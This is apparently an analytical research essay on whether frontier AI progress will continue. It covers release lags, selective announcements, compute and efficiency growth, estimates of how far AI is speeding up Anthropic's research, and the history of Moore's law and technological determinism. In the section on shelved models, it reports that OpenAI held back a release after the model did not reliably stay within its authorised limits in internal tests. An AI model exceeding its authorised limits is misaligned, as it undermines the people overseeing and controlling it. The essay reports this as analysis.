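That limits how far ahead the four companies could have been. The date is 15 weeks after the start of February and seven weeks after the end of March, so whatever lead they had in that period had mostly disappeared within two to four months. But a model can be publicly documented without being released. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test results in April but gave only selected organisations access to the model, so ordinary customers could have been further behind than the comparison implies. The comparison also leaves out models still in training.

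METR could not put the gap into hours, because the best agents already came close to the maximum on its tasks. One can make a rough estimate by assuming that internal and public models follow the same exponential trend:

internal horizon / public horizon = 2^(lead / doubling time)

With METR's doubling time of 129 days, a lead of two and a half months makes the internal model's horizon about 1.5 times as long, and a lead of seven months makes it about 3.1 times as long. If models improved twice as fast, a lead of two and a half months would make it about 2.3 times as long. The gap in ability can therefore widen even if companies release models as promptly as before.

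A change in the delay also distorts the pace that the public sees. If a company always waits equally long, its public models improve as fast as its internal ones, only later. Otherwise:

public pace = internal pace × (1 − monthly change in the delay, in months)

If the release delay grows steadily from two months to five over a year, it grows by a quarter of a month each month, so public models improve 25% more slowly than internal ones. If it instead shrinks from five months to two, public models improve 25% faster than internal ones, even though the research hasn't changed.

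Some of the progress since 2023 probably came about in this second way. GPT-4 reached the public about seven months after its pretraining ended, and Mythos 5.2 two or three months after its training ended. If these two models were typical of their years, the delay shrank by about four and a half months over 44 months, which would have made public progress about 10% faster than internal progress. Two models from different companies are weak evidence, but the calculation suggests the effect was modest. The delay also cannot keep shrinking for long, because a company cannot release a model before it finishes training.

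### Eight signals and what followed

Only Anthropic has allowed such a detailed assessment of its pace. For other companies and earlier years, the evidence consists of individual cases in which people learned of a model before they could use it.

| Signal | Date of signal | What the public got | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report that OpenAI's Orion was a smaller advance than hoped | November 2024 | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 3½ months |
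| OpenAI's experimental model reaches a gold-medal score at the mathematics olympiad | July 2025 | GPT-5 in August, which was a different model | Several months at least, by OpenAI's plan |
| Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, with limited access | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 2 months |
| OpenAI warns of the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra from 3 September, with those abilities restricted | 27 days |
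| Anthropic's Model 3 finishes training | August or September 2026 | Mythos 5.2, a variant, November 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Google works on Gemini 3.5 Pro | 2026 | No Gemini 3.5 Pro; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September | No release |
| OpenAI plans GPT-6.1 Astra for October | September 2026 | Nothing; OpenAI had shelved the release by 28 September | No release |
| OpenAI's mathematics model produces research results | September 2026 | 722 manuscripts on 6 October, but not the model | Unreleased on that date |

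In every case where a release followed, the signals had correctly indicated the direction of progress. Even Orion, the weakest case, became GPT-4.5, a slight improvement on GPT-4. The olympiad model is harder to trace to a release. OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it had solved five of that year's six problems, and said that it did not plan to release anything so good at mathematics for several months. But by September 2026 the public had access to comparable ability through OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which QbitAI reported that month had solved nearly every problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

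The two shelved models show that a finished or planned model may not be released. United Daily News reported in October 2026 that Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, but by then Google had announced a newer flagship, so its customers could still expect a better model. GPT-6.1 Astra is a more serious counterexample to premise 3. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI dropped the October release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. If the fault lies in how OpenAI trains its strongest models, the next one may have the same fault, and developing more capable models would not bring a release any closer.

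The size of an advance is harder to infer, because a company's internal models can differ greatly from what it sells. OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The released version refuses advanced hacking requests, so customers did not receive the full advance. Companies can also use much more computing power on a problem than a customer could, something like 10,000 times more according to Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes. A striking internal result may therefore depend as much on the computing power used as on the model.

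When the public did get the model or a close successor, the wait was between one and three and a half months. That fits Buck and Anders' guess of two and a half months, but the average of these lags is not a reliable estimate of the normal delay. Most of the lags are measured from the day the public heard of a model, which may be long after its training ended. GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February 2025, according to Epoch AI, but OpenAI must have had at least a version of it when The Information reported on its disappointing quality the previous November. The average also leaves out every model that has not been released. This makes the delay look shorter than it is, just as a medical study underestimates survival if it leaves out the patients who are still alive.

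### Which results reach the public

These eight cases are not a random sample of internal models, because a laboratory can announce only its successes and seldom reports a training run it abandons. OpenAI would probably not have announced an olympiad model that solved two problems out of six. Journalists were the first to report the bad news about Orion and GPT-6.1 Astra.

Selective announcements can hide a slowdown in research, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose half of a laboratory's internal models are clear improvements, and it announces 80% of those but only 10% of the others. Eight out of nine announcements then concern a real improvement, so an announcement is good evidence of one. Now suppose research gets harder and only one model in five is an improvement. Two-thirds of announcements would still concern a real improvement, so outsiders would still hear mostly good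 news even though the success rate had fallen by more than half.

A laboratory's silence about a model is harder to interpret. With the first set of numbers, a model that the laboratory never mentions has only an 18% chance of being an improvement. If the laboratory kept 60% of its good models secret to protect its lead, the chance would be 40%. An outsider who does not know how often the laboratory does this cannot tell whether an unmentioned model failed or succeeded and is being used privately.

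Selection can also exaggerate the size of an advance. If a laboratory trains five equally good versions of a model, and chance alone makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the five will score about 2.3 points above the average. Epoch's index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so that difference would look like two months of progress. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts call for similar caution. Many include proofs that a computer can check, which is strong evidence that those results are correct, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. But judging the model's ability also requires knowing how many problems it tried and how much computation it used.

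Companies have a financial reason to sound optimistic. When METR's assessment came out, Anthropic was planning a public share sale later that month that could be the largest ever, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Evidence that its models were improving twice as fast would presumably interest investors. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but it depends on the companies for access.

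Yet in this case Anthropic's public account erred toward understatement. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. METR also read a private version, which was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

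The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about that point. It applies when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

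A company in this position has reasons to exaggerate its progress to investors and to understate it where a higher figure would trigger its own safety rules. Readers therefore can't correct its statements by always discounting them. An outsider who reads the underlying data can judge them more accurately. METR had already criticized the February edition of the risk report because the staff survey behind it had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

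A register that recorded each large training run when it started would let people count the failures, as trial registers do for drugs. It could stay confidential if an outside evaluator published only the totals. Regular visits by the evaluator would help, because one who comes only when a model is launched never sees the models the company decided to hold back. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued that assessing a whole company periodically is much more promising than the current practice of assessing each model when it goes on sale.

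## What the trend runs on: compute, money, data and AI labour

A company that stopped making better models would soon have nothing new to release, no matter how quickly it released each one. The pipeline argument therefore depends on the unstated assumption that laboratories will keep finding new results about as fast as they use up old ones. To do so, they need five inputs: training compute, algorithmic efficiency (how much less compute a newer method needs for the same performance), training data, research compute for experiments, and research labour, some of which now comes from AI agents.

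### Effective compute

Forecasters often multiply the first two inputs together:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a laboratory trains with five times as much compute as last year, and its methods need half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute has grown tenfold.

Besides the fivefold yearly growth in training costs, Raffel cites Epoch AI's estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, so efficiency grows about 2.8-fold (2^(12/8)) each year. If the price of compute stays the same, five times the money buys five times the compute, and effective compute grows about 14-fold a year.

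The efficiency figure is the less reliable of the two. Epoch AI warns that such estimates rest on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,400-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which is a factor of only 2.1 a year. The last row below is a hypothetical high value.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly growth of effective compute | Share due to efficiency, on a logarithmic scale |
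|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 10-fold | 31% |
| 2.8-fold | 14-fold | 39% |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 59% |

The measured trend in METR's time horizons is the same whichever row is right. But if training compute stopped growing, progress would continue at more than half its present speed according to the last row, and at less than a third according to the first.

That may still be too optimistic. Gundlach and colleagues argue that most of the past efficiency gain came from methods that help only when compute increases. If they are right, slower growth in compute would also slow improvements in efficiency.

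### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. It assumes that each doubling of the time horizon requires the same multiple of effective compute. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year and the horizon doubling every 129 days, that multiple is about 2.55. The second and third rows below assume that training compute grows only twofold a year instead of fivefold. In the second row, efficiency still improves 2.8-fold a year. In the third, efficiency gains depend entirely on compute growth, so they fall to 1.6-fold a year.

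| | Growth of effective compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Time for a tenfold longer horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 14.1-fold | 129 days | 14.1 months |
| Slowdown, efficiency unaffected | 5.7-fold | 197 days | 21.5 months |
| Slowdown, efficiency falls too | 3.1-fold | 300 days | 32.7 months |

A tenfold increase in the longest time horizon METR has measured, 17.4 hours, would bring it to about a working month. The slowdown delays that increase by 7 months in one case and 19 in the other, and delays a hundredfold increase by twice as long. These figures exclude any speed-up from AI doing more of the research, and no one has tested whether the relation between effective compute and task length stays this simple.

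### Money, chips, power and text

Total spending on data centres is growing much more slowly than fivefold a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres, chips, power and cooling in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026). That is about a 1.7-fold increase. In the third quarter they spent $208.7 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

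Training budgets can grow faster than this total for a while by taking a larger share of it, but not for many years. Raffel mentions leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. If those costs grew fivefold each year, they would reach $250 billion after two years and $1.25 trillion after three, well above the four companies' total planned spending for 2026.

The buyers' finances set another limit. Powell, a sceptic of the boom, calculates in *Oh Jensen! Thermoeconomics of the AI Bubble* that capital spending by five large American technology companies rose from 8.1% of their revenue in 2023 to 34% in 2026. If that share kept growing by the same percentage each year, spending would exceed revenue in a little over two years. The companies already borrow some of the money, and issued more than $200 billion in AI-related bonds in 2025.

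Chips are scarce too. Rental prices for older chips normally fall as newer ones arrive, but between August and October Amazon raised its hourly price for an H100, an Nvidia chip several years old, from $5.19 to $5.97. With prices 15% higher, a fivefold budget buys only 4.3 times the compute. Westenberg notes that the electricity a given chip uses rises roughly in line with the number of calculations, so more compute needs either more power or more efficient chips. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026), an investment analysis optimistic about the laboratories, lists public opposition to new data centres among the things that could prove it wrong.

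Some of the recent pace may also have come from shifting training budgets toward reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of compute spending. While that fraction is small, a laboratory can increase it quickly without increasing its total budget. If the fraction starts at 1% and grows fivefold a year, it reaches 25% after two years and cannot grow fivefold again. From then on, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only a little faster than the total budget.

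Data has no comparable growth rate, because quality matters as well as quantity. Epoch AI suspects that better data explains much of the gain in efficiency. If so, a shortage of good new text could slow efficiency gains. Naam explains that in chess, formal mathematics and parts of programming, machines can generate unlimited training data and check the answers almost perfectly. A shortage of human text would therefore hurt most in fields where only people can judge the result.

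### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Research labour has changed more than any other input. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month, and that the heaviest tenth of users used at least $23,000 worth a day. The median comes to about $50,000 over 21 working days.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. In the passage of its summary that Mowshowitz quotes, METR more cautiously attributes "a majority" of the acceleration to AI. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the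 company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

A rival explanation for the acceleration is a one-off jump in training compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, pointed out that Claude Mythos seemed to cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times larger. Such a jump brings future gains forward, but a company cannot repeat it at every release. METR, which had seen Anthropic's figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Todd, by contrast, had to infer the model's size from its price.

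But training compute is not the same as research compute. In a reply to METR on 28 November, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute, since they now have more ideas to test. Part of what METR credits to AI would then be due to the extra chips. He used an equation from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

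P = L^0.55 · C^0.45

P is the pace of software progress, L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research compute.

Suppose that AI multiplies L by K. The company will buy compute until one more unit is no longer worth its cost. Under the equation, the gain from one more unit is

0.45 · (L/C)^0.55

If every extra unit costs the same, the company ends up with the same ratio of L to C as before, so C also grows K-fold. The pace then rises by a factor of K^0.55 · K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the increase and compute 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes. AI's share is below half, as Tadepalli concludes.

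His result is sensitive to the assumption that every unit of compute costs the same. A company that wants more research compute has to buy it in a tight market or take it from training and paying customers, so each extra unit is likely to cost more than the last. If the cost of an extra unit rises as C^m, the best response to a K-fold increase in labour is to raise compute by a factor of K^(0.55/(0.55 + m)), and AI's share of the joint effect is (0.55 + m)/(1 + m).

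| Rise in unit cost when research compute doubles | Growth in compute when labour doubles | AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0-fold | 44% |
| 15% | 1.7-fold | 50% |
| 50% | 1.4-fold | 57% |
| 100% | 1.3-fold | 62% |
| Compute cannot grow | None | 80% |

A 15% cost increase per doubling is enough to bring AI's share back to half. Amazon's price rise makes constant cost doubtful, but it doesn't measure how much cost rises per doubling, because it reflects demand from the whole market. The table still supports Tadepalli's broader point, because AI keeps METR's full 80% only if research compute did not respond at all.

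The weights in the equation are also uncertain. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. If the two losses are equally bad, then 0.7^β = 0.6^α. Since the weights add up to one, labour's is 0.41 and compute's is 0.59. At constant cost, these weights would reduce AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to 33%. Answers to a hypothetical question at another company are weak evidence, but they support Tadepalli's view.

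Outsiders have no record of how fast Anthropic's research compute grew. That growth can explain some of the acceleration only if it sped up after October 2025, because the earlier pace already reflects steady growth. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, which would help show whether growth sped up if the figures went back far enough.

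METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because they may be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made its researchers faster, then without AI it would have had neither the chips nor the speedup, and it makes sense to credit AI with the whole effect. The split between compute and AI matters more to someone deciding whether to limit research compute, which Tadepalli thinks regulators should consider. METR's main estimate is a 1.9-fold acceleration, and 80% of that on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 1.67. In Tadepalli's constant-cost case, keeping research compute on its old path would have cut the factor to 1.33.

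### How much faster researchers would have to be

The same equation gives a check on METR's estimate. To speed up progress 1.67-fold, AI would have to multiply research labour by 1.67 if compute rose in proportion, and by 2.5 if compute stayed fixed. OpenAI's researchers implied a multiple of 1.67 when they said they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep their agents, since that makes 60 people with agents as productive as 100 without.

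Some Anthropic staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls in October, Infobae reports, saying that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. With no extra compute, 12 times the labour would nearly quadruple the pace of progress, well above METR's upper figures. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought, and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by as much.

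Greenblatt had already doubted a more modest claim, that AI had made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that Anthropic would then have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which it had no AI but its technical employees got four hours of work done in every hour, meetings included. He thought that very unlikely. A researcher writing for METR (2026) in July guessed that Anthropic's research would double its pace when AI made researchers about 3.5 times as productive, not counting any added compute. Greenblatt's equation gives the same answer, since 3.5^0.55 is 1.99.

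### Bottlenecks and the feedback loop

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data. But it said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it was not confident in its current view. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the analysis from the public version. The finding is therefore a modest reason to expect the pace to hold through most of 2027.

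Further ahead, the question is whether AI labour can replace compute. Greenblatt's equation has no ceiling, so enough labour can produce any pace of progress with a fixed number of chips. Economists often use a formula in which inputs can be harder to replace:

P = (½ · L^ρ + ½ · C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the scarcer input sets a limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that with a ρ of −0.2, unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up progress only about 30-fold if compute stayed fixed. With the equal weights above, the limit is 2⁵, or 32.

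| AI multiplies research labour by | Pace under Greenblatt's equation | Pace with ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 10 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 |

The two formulas give nearly the same result when labour doubles, so Anthropic's experience so far cannot show which is right, but their forecasts differ greatly once AI does most of the work. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports that experts disagree wildly about this. Some expect AI systems to find better algorithms that make still better AI systems, while others expect scarce compute or the growing difficulty of finding new algorithms to block the process. The shortage of chips also limits AI labour, because agents run on the same chips that researchers need for experiments.

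Naam estimated in September, before METR's assessment, that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. A simple growth model shows what that would mean. Let r be the further improvement that each unit of improvement produces through faster research. One unit then leads to r more, which lead to r² more, and so on:

growth with the loop = growth without it / (1 − r)

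The loop sustains itself when r reaches 1. If Naam is right, r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI speeds up progress by only 11 to 25%. METR estimates a speedup of 67%, which would correspond to an r of 0.4. Even then, the loop would die out if people stopped adding chips, money and researchers.

The comparison is loose, because the formula describes steady long-run growth, while Anthropic's use of AI has changed greatly within a year. The loop could also get stronger as agents take over more of the work. Naam observes that AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of Anthropic's research tasks, but that the company's graph includes no tasks that AI completed autonomously. METR also heard that AI mostly assists people, and saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Naam expects very rapid progress and acknowledges that he may be underestimating AI, as many forecasters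 have.

### The supersonic airliner

As long as the loop cannot sustain itself, someone has to pay for growing inputs. Raffel's comparison is with supersonic flight, a trend that engineers could have continued but customers would not fund. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Only British Airways and Air France had it in their fleets, fourteen aircraft in total, and other airlines dropped their options to buy. Most passengers did not value a faster crossing enough to pay several times the fare.

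Raffel suspects that many users of language models are close to the same point. He retells Simon Willison's story of asking Anthropic's Fable to fix a simple fault in a user interface. Fable built its own system for running the program and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He adds that, as coding agents, open models small enough for ordinary consumer hardware now approach the usefulness of the best closed models of late 2025.

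OpenAI has already had one product like Concorde. GPT-4.5 was expensive, and the company soon withdrew it from its developer API. Powell also describes businesses that adopted AI to raise productivity and are now returning to cheaper human labour, after employees used it for trivial tasks just to meet usage targets.

Other evidence points to strong demand. Customers are renting old chips at rising prices, and Morningstar reports that Anthropic made an operating profit in the first two quarters of 2026, with demand for running its models growing faster than the cost of research and training. Rental prices are weaker evidence, because laboratories spending investors' money also push them up. The operating profit is stronger evidence because it depends on customers, but it represents only half a year at one company. Covering today's costs is also much easier than covering costs that grow fivefold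 each year.

Expensive abilities also get cheaper faster in language models than in airliners. Concorde's fares never came down to those of a 747. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, an ability that costs too much today will cost an eighth as much in two years. High prices may therefore delay an advance without preventing it. Falling costs can also hurt the companies that pay for the next advance, because customers satisfied with last year's ability can soon buy it for much less, perhaps from a competitor. Morningstar lists widespread use of open models near the frontier among the main threats to its optimistic view.

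Models could keep improving even if buyers stopped paying for ever larger training runs. If training compute stayed flat and efficiency kept rising 2.8-fold a year, the time horizon would double about every 11 months instead of every four. Progress would be slower than that if the efficiency gains depend on growing compute. Raffel would welcome a change of direction, since he thinks the most prudent course may be to greatly shrink models that are already good enough.

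## Technological determinism: what it claims and whether it applies

Language models keep improving only while people go on paying for chips, power and research. Critics who call the pipeline argument deterministic say it leaves those people out. But scholars use "determinism" for several claims, some much easier to defend than others.

### Inventions in a fixed order

*Do Machines Make History?*, by the economist Heilbroner (1967), is the best-known defence of a determinist claim. Heilbroner found two claims in Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill one with the industrial capitalist. The first is that inventions arrive in a fixed order, and the second is that each stage of technology imposes its own way of organising work and society. Only the first bears on whether language models will keep improving, since the second is about what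 happens once people use them.

Heilbroner believed in the fixed order. In his view no society could reach the steam-mill without first mastering the hand-mill, or nuclear power without first mastering electricity. He knew of no empirical studies of the question and offered three pieces of suggestive evidence:

- Several people often make the same invention at about the same time, as if they were all working along one frontier of knowledge.
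- Most advances are small steps from what already exists. Nobody tried to get power from the atom in 1700.
- Many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years.

The third is the weakest, because it shows only that people are willing to make predictions, not that their predictions have been right. The first also proves less than he wanted. In a footnote he quotes a count of 21 basically different means of flying, which suggests that people who want to fly will find some way to do it, but doesn't show which one they will find.

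His explanation of why the order exists is a better argument. To build a steam engine, people needed to know how steam behaves and to cast large iron cylinders accurately, which James Watt and Matthew Boulton found difficult. Hero of Alexandria had built a small steam machine in antiquity, but he had no metalworking industry to turn it into a source of power. Similarly, the reinforcement learning used to make reasoning models needs a pretrained model that already gets some hard problems right.

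Heilbroner restricted his claim to "those societies that are interested in originating and applying such a technology". Interchangeable parts, for example, appeared first in France and then independently in England, but neither country adopted them widely, for lack of government interest or demand. They succeeded in the United States, where the government supported them, labour was expensive and there was no guild tradition. So in the standard determinist text, the pace and uses of technology depend on society. The
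 text offers only an order of steps without dates, so nobody can use it to forecast next year's models.

### Other claims under the same name

The political scientist Bruce Bimber sorted the literature into three senses of determinism in 1990. In the strict sense, the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, so what people want makes no difference. In the second, people have come to judge everything by efficiency and productivity, and technology seems to run by itself only because they apply no other standard. In the third, inventions have consequences that nobody intended. Bimber thought only the strict sense deserved the name, because the cause in the second is people's attitudes, which could change, and the third means only that people cannot foresee everything.

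Allan Dafoe, another political scientist, complained in 2015 that critics used the word "determinism" mainly to dismiss claims. He preferred to treat it as a matter of degree, asking how far technology develops independently of anyone's control and how strongly it shapes society. Determinists and their opponents can then both be right, at different scales. A historian who follows one product for five years sees arguments, accidents and decisions, but comparing continents over centuries reveals patterns that nobody chose.

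Dafoe also proposed economic and military competition as a mechanism. When a new method makes companies or armies stronger, some adopt it. Those that refuse lose customers or wars until they copy it or disappear, and eventually nearly everyone uses it, although each was free to refuse. This explanation doesn't depend on machines having an inner logic, and it can be tested. It implies that people have less choice the more they would lose by refusing, and very little if refusing would ruin them.

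### Trajectories, momentum and social shaping

Several other theories explain why technology so often follows a regular path without assuming that it had to. The economist Giovanni Dosi wrote in 1982 that engineers in a field usually share a paradigm, an agreed set of problems worth solving and ways to solve them. Progress within a paradigm follows what he called a trajectory, which is cumulative and fairly regular because everyone works on the same trade-offs. This shared focus also blinds engineers to other approaches. Economic interests and institutions help decide which paradigm wins.

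The transformer trained with ever more compute looks like such a paradigm. Dosi's theory would predict steady improvement and little money for rival designs while the paradigm lasts, but it gives no assurance about what happens when the paradigm runs out.

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, said that large technical systems gain momentum as they grow. People can shape a young system easily. Later it includes factories, careers and debts, and the people who depend on it look for ways to keep it going. One of his cases was the German chemical company BASF, which had learned to make ammonia at very high pressure. After the First World War, it needed new uses for its engineers and equipment, so it moved on to wood alcohol and then to petrol made from coal. The petrol could not compete with cheap oil, and in 1933 the company, by then part of IG Farben, secured a price guarantee from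 the Nazi government.

AI companies now have momentum of this kind in their data centres, their staff and the bonds that paid for both. But while a dam can run for a century, these companies have to replace their chips after several years to stay at the frontier, so their momentum lasts only as long as investors are willing to pay for new ones.

Sociologists who study the social shaping of technology argue that "better" has more than one meaning. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle as an example in 1984. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was fast and daring, while many other people found it dangerous. Inventors offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration, and sporting cyclists laughed at it until it won races. If language models had had different customers and tests, the money spent on making them good at programming and mathematics might have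 produced models that are better at teaching or at judging an argument, and METR's charts would hardly show the improvement. This is a reason not to call the path those charts measure the only possible one, but it is no reason to expect that path to end.

### Moore's law

These theories share a test case, Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the chips that were cheapest per component had doubled every year since 1959. He predicted that such chips would have 65,000 components by 1975. That year, he changed the doubling time to two years.

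Tuomi made the most thorough attack in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), calling the law "a compact and a deceptively exact way to express beliefs in technological determinism". He showed that people had kept changing what the law described. Moore himself first applied it to the cheapest chips and later to the most complex ones. Writers applied it to transistors in the 1980s, then to processor power and later the price of computing in the 1990s, usually with a doubling or halving every 18 months.

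The evidence often failed to match. When Moore reviewed his forecast in 1975, he found that chips had grown 20 times larger and components about 32 times denser, which accounts for a 640-fold increase. He was explaining a chip with about 64,000 components, so he credited the missing factor of 100 to clever design. But the device he had in mind stored only 16,384 bits, and Intel introduced its first 64-kilobit chip in 1979. As for prices, the studies available around 1990 had found that computing became 20 to 30% cheaper each year. At that rate the price halves in about two to three years. (Tuomi's own conversion, to 32 and 45 months, is too long.)

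Tuomi objected most to the idea that the growth needed no outside cause. An exponential curve describes something whose growth depends only on its present size, like money in a savings account. But chipmakers had repeatedly run into trouble and recovered each time because a new market opened up, first clocks and calculators, then larger computers, the IBM PC and the web.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, replied in 2003 that the exact doubling time of chips was beside the point. By his reckoning, the computation that a dollar buys had grown exponentially since about 1900. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors had sustained this growth for nearly six decades before anyone made an integrated circuit. He counted chips as the fifth technology to sustain it and expected a sixth to follow.

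Tuomi refuted the precise law, but Kurzweil's larger point stands, since computers improved enormously on any of the measures. Still, a chart of five successive technologies does not explain why each arrived in time. Kurzweil attributed this to a general law of accelerating returns, under which wars and depressions hardly affect the curve. Of the people in this dispute, he came closest to technological determinism in Bimber's strict sense.

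### A trend kept up by belief

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gave a different explanation of technological trajectories, which Mollick (2006) takes up in a history of Moore's law. MacKenzie argued that a trajectory can continue because people expect it to. A chipmaker that expects its rivals to double the number of transistors in two years has to plan for the same date or lose its customers. Its rivals reason the same way, so each company spends what it must to keep up, and the doubling arrives on schedule, confirming the expectation. According to Mollick, foreign competition established the law as a fact in the industry, as one would expect from Dafoe's mechanism.

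Tuomi rejects this view too, and denies that Moore's law drove anything. Yet he also describes how Robert Noyce, at Fairchild in the early 1960s, promised to sell chips for much less than they then cost to make because he expected the cost to fall. Tuomi says this practice became an axiom of the industry. This suggests that belief got the factories built, but that it could not by itself supply the buyers, who came because other people invented uses for chips.

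From the early 1990s, American chip companies, later joined by others from around the world, published a shared roadmap that set out what each step of manufacturing had to achieve for each coming generation of chips. They marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. Makers of lenses or chemicals could see years ahead what their customers would need. Heilbroner had pointed out that many industries must change together before a new technology works, and the roadmap was meant to coordinate such changes. The 2001 edition looked ahead to 2016 and warned that most known techniques would approach or reach their limits within 10 to 15 years.

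The historian Tom Misa credits the law's long life to these roadmaps, changes within the industry and three shifts in American government policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Prof. Tom Misa at the Wilson Lecture Series*. The law looked unstoppable until about 2004, when Intel and AMD hit a "thermal wall" and had to switch to chips with several processor cores. In a later talk, Misa (2019) looks for a middle way between determinism and the view that society decides everything. He divides history into eras whose economic and political structures favour some technologies over others, and he dates the era of Moore's law from 1975 to 2005.

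The trend also became much more expensive to maintain. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Their calculation rests on a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

Density grew by about 35% a year throughout, while effort rose 18-fold, so by the end each unit of effort produced one-eighteenth as much growth.

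One can use these numbers to ask what would have happened if the industry had never hired more researchers. Assume that productivity fell because denser chips are harder to improve, so that growth with constant effort is

g = 0.35 · A^(−0.19)

where A is density relative to 1971. The exponent is the value at which an 18-fold rise in effort would exactly have kept growth steady until 2014. With effort frozen at its 1971 level, density would have doubled about 10 times by 2014 instead of about 22 times, and the last doubling time would have been nearly eight years instead of two. The assumption is crude, but the size of the difference shows how much of the famous straight line consisted of decisions to spend more.

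A trend can be real and predictable even though it results from people's choices. Nobody has to drive at eight in the morning, yet a traffic engineer can forecast the rush-hour queue within a few per cent, because thousands of people have the same reasons to be on the road and their individual whims cancel out. One person's change of mind has little effect on a trend like this, but forecasts of it fail when something changes everyone's reasons at once, as a school holiday does for traffic.

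Individual decisions cancel out less in AI than on a motorway, because a handful of companies make most of the decisions that advance the frontier. These companies also share investors, chip suppliers and governments, so a single shock could affect all of them.

### The case against inevitability

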